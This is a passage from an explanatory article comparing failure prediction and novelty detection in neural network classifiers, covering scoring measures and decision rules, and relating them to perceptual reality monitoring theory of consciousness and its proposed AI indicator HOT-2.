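# Failure prediction and novelty detection as tests of whether an internal representation is reliable

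## What are failure prediction and novelty detection, and how is each scored?

Failure prediction and novelty detection are two ways of monitoring a trained neural network. Failure prediction means identifying which of the network's answers are wrong, on the kind of input it was trained for. Novelty detection means identifying which inputs are unlike the training data. Engineers want both because a network that reads medical scans or steers a car will produce an answer for any input, and somebody has to know when to disregard that answer. Mostly separate research communities have studied the two, using separate tests. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) criticised this separation at length. The difference between the tasks also matters for the study of consciousness. Perceptual reality monitoring theory holds that a perceptual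 state is conscious when a higher-order mechanism marks it as a reliable reflection of the world now, and either task could look like a test of such a mechanism.

### From a photograph to a score

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Its makers show a neural network many labelled photographs, the training data, and adjust the network's internal weights until its answers match the labels. When a new photograph comes in, the network turns the pixels into a long list of numbers, its internal features, which reflect whatever patterns helped to separate cats from dogs during training. A final layer combines the features into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax then converts the logits *z* into positive numbers that add up to one:

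*p*(class *k*) = exp(*z_k*) / [sum of exp(*z_j*) over all classes *j*]

With a logit of 3 for dog and 1 for cat, softmax gives dog 88% and cat 12%. "Dog" is the top answer.

This formula uses only the differences between logits, so logits of −2 and −4 give the same 88% as 3 and 1. The percentages also always add up to 100 across the classes in the training data, which leaves no share for "neither". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier, which may label an airplane as one of the two animals with high confidence if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs.

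A monitoring score is a number assigned to each input or answer, and a low score means that the input or answer should not be trusted. The user picks a threshold, accepts every answer whose score reaches it, and discards the rest or passes them to a person. Some scores use the network's logits or softmax output, and others use its features. For example, the Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of the nearest training class, allowing for how widely the features normally spread.

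### Right or wrong, familiar or novel

How good a monitoring score is depends on what it is supposed to separate. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish a "failure label", which marks a case as bad if the top answer is wrong, from an "outlier label", which marks it as bad if the input came from outside the training distribution, whether or not the answer is correct.

Failure prediction, which many papers call misclassification detection, uses the failure label only on familiar inputs, meaning inputs from the same distribution as the training data. A good score ranks wrong answers below right ones. Novelty detection, usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in machine learning, uses the outlier label on a mixture of familiar and novel inputs. Here, a good score ranks novel inputs below familiar ones.

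Suppose the classifier labels an ordinary photograph of a dog curled up in shadow as "cat". The score should be low for failure prediction, because the label is wrong, but high for novelty detection, because the network was trained on photographs like this one. The same score therefore can't be right for both tasks. Most of the disagreement between them comes from familiar kinds of pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

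Failure labels also depend on the trained network, so retraining it changes which photographs count as failures, while the airplane stays novel. Jaeger and colleagues point out that this makes failure prediction awkward to score, because many monitoring methods change how the network trains and each is then tested on a different set of errors. A method that damages the classifier may add errors that are easy to detect, and score better as a result.

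Inputs can be unlike the training data in two ways. In a new-class shift, they belong to categories on which the network never trained, such as the airplane, so no answer the classifier can give is right. In a covariate shift, the look of the inputs changes but the correct answer does not. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, stress that a blurry dog is still a dog, and so is a dog of a breed missing from the training photographs. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) formally defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images that leaves the probability of each label given the image fixed. Under new-class shift, which the paper calls semantic shift, the old and new sets of labels have no member in common.

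Researchers disagree about whether a novelty detector should flag the blurry dog. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) found that earlier work either left such images out of the test or counted them as novel. They objected that counting them as novel contradicts the main aim of machine learning, which is to cope with inputs beyond the training set. If the classifier correctly labels the image "dog", flagging it is a success if such images count as novel and a false alarm if they don't. Most novelty benchmarks rely on new-class shift, which gives cleaner labels.

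Whether an input counts as novel can depend on what the network learned as well as on its training labels. The *ImageNet-OOD* paper describes a hypothetical classifier trained on dogs and vehicles and then shown a cat. The cat is a new class according to the labels. But the network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is only an unusual animal and the answer "dog" is less absurd than it looks.

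Several of these papers use "failure detection" to cover every wrong answer, including any answer to an unfamiliar input such as an airplane. Failure prediction covers only wrong answers on familiar inputs. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this narrower task deserves attention because most inputs to a deployed system come from classes it knows, and the system still makes many mistakes on them.

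### One score tried on both tasks

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) first brought the two tasks together in their modern form in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which tested a single score on both. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Their score was the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability the classifier gives its top answer, which is 88% for the dog photograph above. It takes almost no extra computation and needs no further training.

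The main measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good case has a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 50%, a perfect ranking 100%, and a fully reversed ranking 0%. Computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. A good case is a right answer in failure prediction and a familiar input in novelty detection, so the same score has a separate AUROC for each test.

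Hendrycks and Gimpel ran the test on images, text and speech. A selection of their results:

| Training data | Wrong answers on test data | Failure AUROC | Novel inputs | Novelty AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 97% | Other characters, grey photographs, noise | 91% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 93% | Scenes, noise | 96% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 87% | Scenes, noise | 90% |
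| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 82% | Product reviews, professional film reviews | 94% |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 89% | Posts on 5 held-out subjects | 75% |
| Newspaper text, parts of speech | 3.7% | 96% | Weblog sentences | 61% |

MSP does far better than guessing on both tasks in nearly every row, but in some rows it is better at failure prediction and in others at novelty detection. The gap is largest for the newspaper tagger, where MSP ranks the tagger's errors almost perfectly but barely separates weblog words from newspaper words. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblog text is unusually close to the training text. Weblogs also use the same parts of speech as newspapers, so this is closer to covariate shift than to new classes, and a low novelty score is not obviously a defect. The low novelty score in the newsgroup row is more likely to be a real weakness,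 because the held-out subjects are new classes.

The probabilities themselves were unreliable. Wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had an average top probability of 80%, and random noise fed to the digit classifier averaged 91%. MSP still worked as a ranking because correct answers on familiar inputs tended to score even higher. The 88% on the dog photograph therefore doesn't mean the answer has an 88% chance of being right.

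The paper describes the familiar images in its novelty test in one place as the correctly classified test images and in another as all the test images. The difference matters on CIFAR-100, where one familiar image in five is misclassified. Misclassified images tend to have low MSP, so leaving them out makes novelty detection look easier.

The networks in that early work were tiny by present standards, but MSP is still in use. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with methods from several research traditions and found that none beat a plain softmax score across a realistic range of failures. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) still uses the top class probability as its standard baseline, and Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, call MSP "a strong single-score baseline" for the two tasks together.

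### Thresholds and error rates

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a user has to choose one. A common complement is the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), which is the share of bad cases that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of good cases pass. Lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a method called ODIN, reported that the share of novel images that passed fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% with ODIN.

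In the ODIN paper, the 95% of familiar images that are "correctly classified" are those accepted as familiar, whether or not the network named the animal correctly. Papers also differ in which inputs they treat as positive, which matters when comparing their figures. Zhang and colleagues treat novel inputs as positive, so their threshold catches 95% of the novel images and the reported figure is the share of familiar images flagged by mistake. Swapping which inputs are positive leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95 substantially.

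Neither measure reflects how often the classifier is wrong. A network that makes two errors in a thousand answers can have the same failure AUROC as one that makes two hundred. The risk-coverage curve does reflect the error rate. Coverage is the fraction of answers the user accepts, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold falls from accepting only the highest-scoring answer to accepting all of them. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, drew the curve for a CIFAR-100 classifier with MSP as the score. Accepting every answer gave a risk of about 29%, and accepting only the higher-scoring half gave about 6%. A score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would have kept the risk at zero up to about 71% coverage, the share of answers that were right.

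The area under this curve, AURC, condenses it to one number. For *n* answers,

AURC = (1/*n*) × [risk of the top 1 + risk of the top 2 + … + risk of all *n*]

which is, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains, the plain average of the error rates at evenly spaced levels of coverage. Lower is better. AURC falls when the ranking improves and also when the classifier makes fewer mistakes, and Jaeger and colleagues recommend it for that reason. It does not reach zero unless the classifier is perfect. In the CIFAR-100 example the best possible value was about 0.048, and Geifman and colleagues subtract this floor to get an "excess AURC" for comparing scores across problems.

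### Ten photographs

A monitoring score can do well on one task and badly on the other. For example, the cat-dog classifier receives ten photographs. Eight are familiar, and it gets six of those right and two wrong. The other two show airplanes. The score ranks the two familiar photographs the classifier got wrong highest, then the six it got right, then the airplanes.

Novelty detection is scored by comparing each of the eight familiar photographs with each of the two airplanes. The familiar photograph scores higher in all 16 pairs, so the novelty AUROC is 100%. Failure prediction leaves out the airplanes and is scored by comparing each of the six right answers with each of the two wrong ones. The right answer scores higher in none of the 12 pairs, so the failure AUROC is 0%. A threshold that accepts all the familiar photographs accepts no airplanes, so the novelty FPR95 is 0%. A threshold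 that accepts all the right answers also accepts both wrong ones, so the failure FPR95 is 100%.

The AURC over the eight familiar photographs is equally bad. The two top-ranked answers are wrong, so the first two risks are 1. The remaining risks are 2/3, 2/4 and so on down to 2/8, and the average of all eight is 0.55. If the two wrong answers were ranked last, the first six risks would be 0 and the average would be about 0.05. A user who relied on this detector to pick the safest cat-or-dog answers would therefore start with the two wrong ones, even though it detects novelty perfectly.

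Other orderings of the same ten photographs give other combinations:

| Order, highest score first | Failure AUROC | Novelty AUROC | AURC, familiar photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right, airplanes | 0% | 100% | 0.55 |
| Airplanes, right, wrong | 100% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Right, airplanes, wrong | 100% | 75% | 0.05 |
| Right, wrong, airplanes | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |

The last row shows that the tasks do not contradict each other, since a single score can be perfect at both. The best rule for one task still differs from the best rule for the other, which is a problem for real scores. The score in the row above ranks all six right answers above all four bad ones, which is all a cautious user could want, but its novelty AUROC is only 0.75 because it ranks two mistakes on familiar photographs below the airplanes.

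A weakness of AURC is that it weights confident errors heavily. In the example, an error in first place enters all eight averages and adds 0.34 to AURC, about 22 times as much as the 0.016 added by an error in last place. To reduce this imbalance, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the accepted errors by the number of all answers instead of the number accepted, which would lower the ratio here to 8. When the paper applied the new measure to 13 scores on six datasets, the ranking of the scores changed substantially on five of them. AURC remains the usual choice, but a small difference in it is weak evidence that one monitor is better than another.

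Perceptual reality monitoring theory holds that consciousness depends on a mind checking its own perceptual signals. What such a check would catch depends on which task it performs. A novelty detector could accept a familiar-looking signal that is wrong about the world and reject an accurate first sight of something strange, while failure predictors have been tested only on familiar kinds of signals. If the theory is right, a high score on one task could be evidence for the mechanism while a high score on the other is not, and possibly neither is.

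## What does perceptual reality monitoring theory say a monitor must judge?

Perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM) is a higher-order theory of consciousness, meaning that it holds a mental state to be conscious only if the mind also represents itself as being in that state. In PRM, an automatic mechanism called the reality monitor, or "discriminator", produces this extra representation. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau developed the theory, and Michel's *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* describes step by step how the mechanism could work. The theory's own texts sometimes differ on exactly what the monitor must judge.

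### Why a brain should not believe all its signals

Michel gives several reasons why neurons that respond to faces also fire when there is no face. Sensory neurons are noisy, and face cells can spontaneously fire at rates as high as those a real face produces. Sensory areas also take part in memory. After a person memorises five objects and waits ten seconds with nothing to look at, researchers can still read the objects' identities and positions from activity in visual areas. Expecting a stimulus can also activate its representation before it appears.

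In all these cases the brain represents something that is not in front of the eyes. A person who believed every such signal would often think that absent things were present, such as a face in an empty room. Similar neural activity should therefore sometimes have different effects on belief, and Michel argues that this requires a gateway between perception and thought. According to PRM, the reality monitor is that gateway.

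### From memories to present perceptions

The term "reality monitoring" comes from memory research. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Sorting Out What is Real* (2017), the psychologist Marcia Johnson coined it for the way people distinguish what is real from what they imagine. Johnson and Carol Raye wrote about it in 1981 in relation to memories, as when people typically wonder whether they locked the door or only thought about locking it. The ability improves during childhood as frontal brain functions develop, and schizophrenia can impair it.

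PRM applies the same question to perception as it happens, so the criterion for passing changes. A memory of a red car that drove by an hour ago may be genuine, but a perceptual monitor has to reject it as a representation of what is on the street now.

Another part of the theory came from machine learning. Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, recount how Samuel Gershman proposed in 2019 that generative adversarial networks (GANs) offer an analogy for consciousness in the brain. A GAN consists of two neural networks in competition. The generator turns random numbers into artificial pictures. The discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and artificial pictures and estimates, for each one, the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, so the artificial pictures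 become more and more convincing. If real and artificial pictures arrive in equal numbers, the best possible estimate for a picture *x* is

P(real, given *x*) = *p*_real(*x*) / [*p*_real(*x*) + *p*_artificial(*x*)]

where *p*_real(*x*) is how likely *x* is among real photographs and *p*_artificial(*x*) is how likely it is among the generator's pictures. Against a perfect generator the two are equal, and the estimate is 50% for every picture.

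This formula concerns only where a picture came from. A photograph of a dog counts as real even if another network would label it "cat". In Gershman's analogy, a higher-order mechanism takes the discriminator's place, and its output amounts to a belief about a lower-level representation. Lau's theory rests on the same contrast between what the brain generates internally and what truly represents the outside world. The analogy is weakest on training, because a GAN's programmer knows which pictures are real and can correct the discriminator, while a brain has no such knowledge and must rely on cues.

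### The monitor's cues and its verdict

The signals that reach the monitor Michel describes have either an external or an internal source, and the internal ones are either noise or top-down activity such as expectation. The monitor's main function is to stop internal signals from having the effects on belief and behaviour that external ones should have. Some signals never reach it because they are too weak or too brief, and others, such as the output of the retina's ganglion cells, have no direct route to it.

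Perhaps the most important cue is the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning how far current activity departs from its usual background level. Thirty spikes a second is a large departure for a neuron that normally fires at five, but a small one for a neuron that normally fires at 28. Another cue is voluntary control, since a signal that changes with a person's intentions is more likely to be self-generated. This cue isn't sufficient alone, because people also change what they see by moving their eyes. The monitor may also use predictability, because internal signals that arise involuntarily are mostly harder to predict than external ones. A random burst of neural activity, for example, is harder to predict than the path of a falling ball.

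A monitor that relies on cues will make mistakes, and PRM uses these mistakes to explain some odd facts about vision. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and can respond correctly to objects that they deny seeing. According to PRM, the damage lowers both signal and noise, but the monitor is still calibrated to the old noise level and so rejects genuine signals as too weak. PRM also explains why stabilised images fade. When a tiny projector mounted on a contact lens keeps a picture fixed on the retina however the eye moves, the picture usually fades from view even though it is still there. According to PRM, the monitor discards the signal because external objects don't normally move with the eyes.

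The monitor outputs a pointer and a verdict. In computing, a pointer is a symbol that gives the address of stored information without copying it. The verdict is about how reliably the signal at that address represents the world right now. If activity at address 101 represents a red dot, the output might mean "101 reflects the world right now" or "101 is internally generated", so the monitor doesn't need a second picture of the dot. Given the first output, a belief-forming system follows the pointer, finds the red dot, and acquires a strong disposition to believe that a red dot is there.

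That disposition remains even if someone reliable explains that there is no dot. According to Michel, a person consciously sees the dot when the monitor sends the belief system a pointer to the dot's representation, and sees it at most unconsciously when the monitor sends none. But the message "101 is internally generated" also contains a pointer, so it is unclear whether a signal judged to be internally generated should be conscious, unconscious, or conscious in some other way, as imagery seems to be.

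Michel illustrates the design with a robot, adapted from a thought experiment by Lau. The robot has colour sensors, which sometimes fire because of noise, and a general system for forming rational beliefs. When its monitor marks activity in the red sensor as reflecting the world, the robot becomes disposed to believe that something red is present. It could report that it still feels the urge to believe this even though it knows there is nothing red. If an engineer stops the monitor from detecting some signals, the robot forms no perceptual beliefs about what those signals represent.

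In a variant, the red and blue sensors give very similar signals. The monitor then points to the same address for both colours, and the robot reports that surfaces people call red and blue look the same to it. Michel suggests that such a robot is as good a guess as any at what a conscious artificial system would be like. The monitor can still miss an error in the robot's belief about colour. If the robot believes a blue surface is red, there is still good reason for the monitor to mark the signal as reflecting the world, because light from the surface did strike the sensor and raise its activity above the noise.

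### Three meanings of "reliable"

PRM texts use "reliable" in at least three ways. A representation can be reliable because it has an external cause at this moment, and deciding that is a source judgement. It can be reliable because the activity is signal and not random noise. Or it can be reliable because its content is correct, so that there is a dog where the representation puts one. These often go together, but they don't have to:

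| Case | External cause now? | Stands out from noise? | Correct content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak random firing in face cells, empty room | No | No | No |
| Vivid mental image of a dog at the door, no dog there | No | Yes | No |
| The same image when, by chance, a dog is at the door | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dog curled up in shadow, seen as a cat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Star at the limit of vision | Yes | Barely | Yes |

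Gershman's analogy concerns source alone. Michel also stresses source when he states the monitor's function, but he explains how it works in terms of signal and noise. His description of a verdict on how reliably a signal represents the world comes close to a judgement of correctness. Phillips and Brown (2022), reviewing Lau's *In Consciousness We Trust*, summarise the question for Lau's monitor as "roughly, whether it is noise or driven by sensory stimulation", which combines signal and source.

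Kawato and Cortese's own model comes closest to having the monitor judge correctness. In this model, the brain contains many pairs of internal models. One member of each pair infers an interpretation from sensory activity, and the other predicts the activity that interpretation should produce. A monitoring network favours pairs whose two results agree and which also predict rewards well, on the grounds that these best capture the external world. For an animal that hunts by smell in total darkness, the two members of each visual pair would disagree badly, so those pairs would get little weight. Pairs would also disagree if the animal had not yet learned good models of what it was sensing, so this monitor would probably react to unfamiliar things as well. But none of the three meanings requires familiarity, since the first sight of a strange animal can have an external cause, a strong signal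 and correct content.

Visual illusions are a reason to doubt that the monitor judges correctness. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. PRM's defenders cite this as an example of a stubborn percept. A monitor of source would have worked correctly here, because the lines really are on the page, but a monitor of correctness would have failed. The correctness reading could still hold if the monitor is fallible, but the monitor would have to fail in the same way on every viewing, even for people who know the lines are equal.

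Signal strength and correctness are still related. Suppose a robot sees equal numbers of red and blue surfaces, and their average signals differ by one standard deviation of the noise. If the robot guesses as well as possible, it will name the colour correctly 69% of the time. This rises to 84% when the difference is two standard deviations and 93% when it is three. A monitor that tracks signal-to-noise ratio therefore also tracks, on average, how often noise causes perceptual errors. It does not detect errors with other causes, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion.

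### Why such a monitor might have evolved

One evolutionary argument for a reality monitor starts from the slowness of conscious vision. In one experiment, people watched a moving stream of paired lines in which the first pair had a small sideways offset. They could report the direction of the offset 75% of the time, but could only guess when a pair with the opposite offset appeared as much as 450 milliseconds later. According to this argument, if a later event can still change how an earlier one looks, the earlier one was not yet conscious. Consciousness would then come too late to help someone duck a thrown apple, so it must be useful for something slower, such as planning.

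Planning is most useful to animals that can see a long way. A beam of bluish light loses 63% of its strength within 24 metres in clear ocean water, and within 2 to 7 metres in coastal or fresh water. In air the same loss takes more than 25 kilometres. A fish that notices a predator one or two body lengths away has to react at once, while a land animal often has time to simulate several escape routes. If the animal uses its perceptual system for these simulations, it must distinguish them from what it sees. A person who imagines an aggressive dog leaping over a fence should move away from the fence, but shouldn't run as if the dog had already jumped.

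Animals with time to plan also need to know when they have looked long enough. On this account, one monitor both marks the representations that reflect the world now and ends the gathering of evidence once a signal is reliable enough. These two jobs seem to need different judgements. Telling an imagined dog from a real one requires judging where the signal came from, but a signal that is plainly external can still be unreliable, as when a dim shape at dusk deserves a second look.

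Critics dispute the claim that consciousness is slow, because conscious perception could begin quickly, with partial content that later processing revises. In some experiments where a second stimulus hides the first, people detect the first much better when they answer fast, which suggests that they had the information only briefly. Defenders of the evolutionary argument hold that unconscious vision drives these fast responses. If the critics are right, the link between consciousness and planning is weaker, but an animal that imagines things still has to distinguish them from things it sees.

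Another objection is that the evolutionary argument appears to assume that the monitor marks only the most probable representation as real, which is the best policy only if all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose a shape on a path has a 70% probability of being a stick and a 30% probability of being a snake, and that treading on a snake is 100 times as bad as needlessly avoiding a stick. Treating the shape as a stick has an expected harm of 0.3 × 100 = 30, while treating it as a snake has an expected harm of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. An animal may therefore do better to keep considering the less likely option.

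The monitor could instead blend the candidates in proportion to their probability, or switch rapidly between them. Something like switching seems to happen when each eye sees a different picture and experience alternates between the two. If the brain also assumes that the world is fairly stable, all these policies could produce the single, slowly changing experience people normally have, so ordinary experience doesn't show which one the brain uses. The objection matters here because a "real" judgment might depend on how harmful a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. With a machine's monitoring score, the user decides how to weigh that harm when setting the threshold.

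### What the theory leaves open

Phillips and Brown regard Lau's account as more a promising sketch than a finished theory. They object that it gives little computational detail beyond the comparison with GANs, and little biological detail beyond placing the monitor in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Michel's cues and Kawato and Cortese's equations partly answer this objection, but they belong to different proposals. Michel's monitor compares activity with background noise, while Kawato and Cortese's compares the results of paired models.

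Phillips and Brown are also unsure what the monitor tags. It could be single neurons, groups of neurons, particular levels of processing, or the entire visual hierarchy. A single verdict on the whole hierarchy could not distinguish a partial error from a complete one. When someone mistakes a dog in shadow for a cat, for example, the visual system may have the edges and colours right and only the animal wrong. The pointer idea doesn't settle what is tagged, because a pointer can refer to a small piece of activity or a large one.

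The monitor must separate perception from memory and imagery as well as from noise, because remembered and imagined scenes are often conscious without seeming present. Phillips and Brown ask whether one system makes all these distinctions in a single decision or several systems make related ones. PRM's defenders have offered two accounts of imagery. In the first, the monitor puts imagery in its own category, which is why imagining feels different from seeing. In the second, conscious imagery gets a weak "real" tag, which other information then overrides. The second account fits experiments in which people mistake their own imagery for a faint stimulus, but it implies that the monitor gets the source wrong whenever someone consciously pictures something.

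Lau doubts that many non-human species are conscious. Phillips and Brown ask how animals without a prefrontal cortex cope with sensory noise, since their sensory neurons are presumably as noisy as ours. If another mechanism filters the noise for them, it is not obvious why that mechanism should have nothing to do with consciousness. The evolutionary argument only partly answers this, because an animal that never simulates has no simulations to confuse with reality but would still have noise. The criticism is damaging if the monitor's essential task is to separate signal from noise, but much less so if its task is to identify sources.

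Phillips and Brown add that one can easily conceive of a system with a reality monitor and no experience. Lau does not claim to have solved that problem. He asks people who doubt that the robot is conscious for a more plausible candidate.

### HOT-2 and how to build it

Researchers have also based a criterion for AI systems on PRM. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) presents a method for deriving "indicators" from neuroscientific theories and using them to help judge how likely a particular AI system is to be conscious. Four indicators in a list the same researchers published in 2023 come from PRM and closely related higher-order theories. The one about monitoring, HOT-2, is "Metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise".

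"Metacognitive" means that the system monitors its own states. The wording contrasts reliability with noise, but the explanation published with it is broader. There, the monitor must distinguish perception from things such as imagination, expectation, dreaming and memory, so it must also judge a representation's source. The explanation also describes the monitor as labelling representations as accurate, which involves judging whether they are correct.

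According to PRM, HOT-1 through HOT-4 are all necessary for consciousness, so a machine that met only HOT-2 would not be conscious. HOT-1 is perception that is generative, top-down or noisy, which gives the monitor both reliable and unreliable representations to sort. HOT-3 requires an agent whose beliefs tend strongly to follow the monitor's judgments. HOT-4 requires a smooth and sparse internal code in which similar things have similar representations.

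The suggested machine versions of HOT-2 share one design, in which a first-order network turns sensory data into representations across several layers. For each layer, a second-order network reads the activity and outputs the probability that the representation is accurate. A reasoning network can then multiply the attention it gives each representation by this probability. It cannot change the probability, so it keeps using a highly rated representation even when it has other evidence that the representation is false, which reproduces the stubbornness of conscious perception.

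The versions differ in how the second-order network learns, and this affects what it ends up judging:

| Source of training | Example | What the network learns to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over time | Compare a momentary representation with its average, in which noise cancels out | Signal or noise |
| Another sense, or movement | Look to check a sound, or move and see whether the object behaves as it should | Correct content |
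| Prediction | Predict the next representation from earlier ones and distrust large errors | Predictability, as a cue to source |
| A model of the world | Estimate how probable it is that the perceived causes are the true ones | Correct content |
| A GAN | Tell real pairs of input and representation from synthetic pairs | Source |

If the first-order network represents the dog in shadow as a cat, a second-order network that learns by checking one sense against another could discover the mistake when the animal barks, and learn to give such representations a low score. In the GAN version, the photograph and the representation "cat" count as a real pair because the first-order network produced that representation from real input, so training would reward the discriminator for accepting the mistake.

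## Why does each task have a different best rule?

If all the relevant probabilities are known, decision theory gives the best rule for failure prediction and a different one for novelty detection. A network can only estimate those probabilities, but the derivations show what a perfect monitor for each task would measure.

### Chow's rule for failure prediction

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, some of them too worn or smudged to name safely. The rule that bears his name compares two costs. Let a right answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1, and a rejection *c*, a number between 0 and 1 that applies whether or not the answer would have been right. For an input *x*, the best answer is the most probable class, and the chance that it is wrong is one minus that class's probability:

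expected cost of accepting = 1 − max P(class | *x*)

cost of rejecting = *c*

Accepting is at least as cheap when

max P(class | *x*) ≥ 1 − *c*

Expected losses on separate inputs add up, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input gives the lowest total. If *c* is 0.2, the rule accepts a prediction only when the top class has a probability of at least 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same value and points out that the exact probability doesn't matter above this threshold, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. With two classes and a *c* above 0.5, the rule never rejects anything, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 50%.

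The cost *c* sets the threshold but doesn't affect the ranking. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, note that ranking familiar inputs by their probability of error gives the lowest possible error rate at every level of coverage. MSP is the network's estimate of the top class probability, so it is a natural score for failure prediction.

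### The density-ratio rule for novelty detection

Now suppose that a share π of all inputs is familiar and the rest are novel. Write p(*x*|familiar) for how densely familiar inputs cluster around *x*, and p(*x*|novel) for the same quantity among novel inputs. A mistake is either a novel input accepted or a familiar one rejected, and both kinds cost the same. Class labels play no part. By Bayes' rule,

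P(familiar | *x*) = π p(*x*|familiar) / [π p(*x*|familiar) + (1 − π) p(*x*|novel)]

The monitor makes the fewest mistakes if it accepts an input whenever this probability exceeds one half. That happens when the first term in the brackets is larger than the second, or

p(*x*|familiar) / p(*x*|novel) > (1 − π) / π

The threshold is 1 when familiar and novel inputs are equally common. If only one input in ten is novel, the threshold falls to 1/9, so the monitor should accept an input unless its density among novel inputs is at least nine times its density among familiar ones.

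When π is one half, the formula for P(familiar | *x*) is the same as the formula for the best GAN discriminator, with "novel" in place of "artificial". Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that π doesn't affect how inputs are ranked, so a score based on the density ratio has the same AUROC however common novel inputs are. The ratio is also the best score when one kind of error, a false alarm or a miss, is worse than the other. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other score detects more novel inputs at a given rate of false alarms.

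### Which class, or how common?

The quantities in the two rules are linked by another use of Bayes' rule:

P(class | *x*) = p(*x*|class) P(class) / p(*x*|familiar)

If every class becomes a million times rarer around *x*, the top and bottom of this fraction shrink by the same factor, so the class probability doesn't change. It therefore measures how likely each class is, assuming the input belongs to one of them, but not how common such an input is. For this reason, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) argue in *Position* that uncertainty about the label presupposes that the input is valid, and that a complete account needs a separate estimate of how probable the input is.

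Engineers knew the distinction long before the current literature on novelty detection. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace "ambiguity rejection" to work of the 1950s and "novelty rejection", also called distance rejection, to the 1980s. They also note that a novelty detector can filter inputs before they reach the classifier, since it needs only the input and the training data, whereas an ambiguity detector needs information from the classifier.

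Researchers often try to detect novelty from label uncertainty by combining several networks, hoping that networks trained separately will agree on familiar inputs and disagree on novel ones. Aldomà and colleagues show that disagreement among *M* networks can add at most log *M* to the uncertainty, however strange the input. When they tested five networks trained on CIFAR-10, pictures of house numbers did not produce systematically more disagreement than familiar photographs. Li and colleagues add that with unlimited familiar data, uncertainty about the network's weights vanishes, and so does the disagreement, even though novel inputs still exist.

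### Two classes on a line

A small example shows the difference. Each input is a single number, and half of all inputs are familiar. Familiar inputs come from two equally likely classes, which follow normal distributions with means −2 and +2 and standard deviation 1. Novel inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10. Rejecting an input incurs a loss of *c* = 0.2.

The best classifier answers "+2" for positive numbers and "−2" for negative ones, and is wrong on 2.3% of familiar inputs. The probability of the +2 class is

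P(+2 class | *x*) = 1 / [1 + exp(−4*x*)]

which reaches 80% at *x* = (ln 4)/4, or about 0.35. Chow's rule therefore rejects everything between −0.35 and 0.35. For the density-ratio rule, the novel density is 1/20 = 0.05 everywhere in the range, and the familiar density falls to that level at about 3.66 on either side. The rule rejects whatever lies further out.

| | Chow's rule | Density-ratio rule |
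|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Between −0.35 and 0.35 | Beyond −3.66 or 3.66 |
| Familiar inputs rejected | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Errors rejected | 58% | Almost none |
| Novel inputs rejected | 3.5% | 63% |

Both rules reject a similar share of familiar inputs, but completely different ones. Chow's rule lowers the error rate among accepted familiar inputs from 2.3% to 1.0%. The density-ratio rule catches only about one error in three million, because a familiar input beyond 3.66 almost certainly belongs to the +2 class, as the classifier predicts.

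At *x* = 9, the input is almost certainly novel, because fewer than one familiar input in a trillion lies further out on that side. But 9 is much closer to the +2 class than to the −2 class, so the top class probability differs from 1 only in the sixteenth decimal place. Chow's rule therefore accepts the input and gives it a higher confidence score than nearly any familiar one. This is correct by the rule's own standard, because a familiar input at 9 would belong to the +2 class.

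The zero for errors in the density-ratio column is fragile, though. Halfway between the classes, the familiar density is 0.054, barely above the novel density of 0.050. If the familiar share drops from 50% to 45%, the threshold rises to 1.22 and the rule also rejects inputs between about −0.30 and 0.30, where more than half of the errors lie. AUROC avoids this dependence on the threshold:

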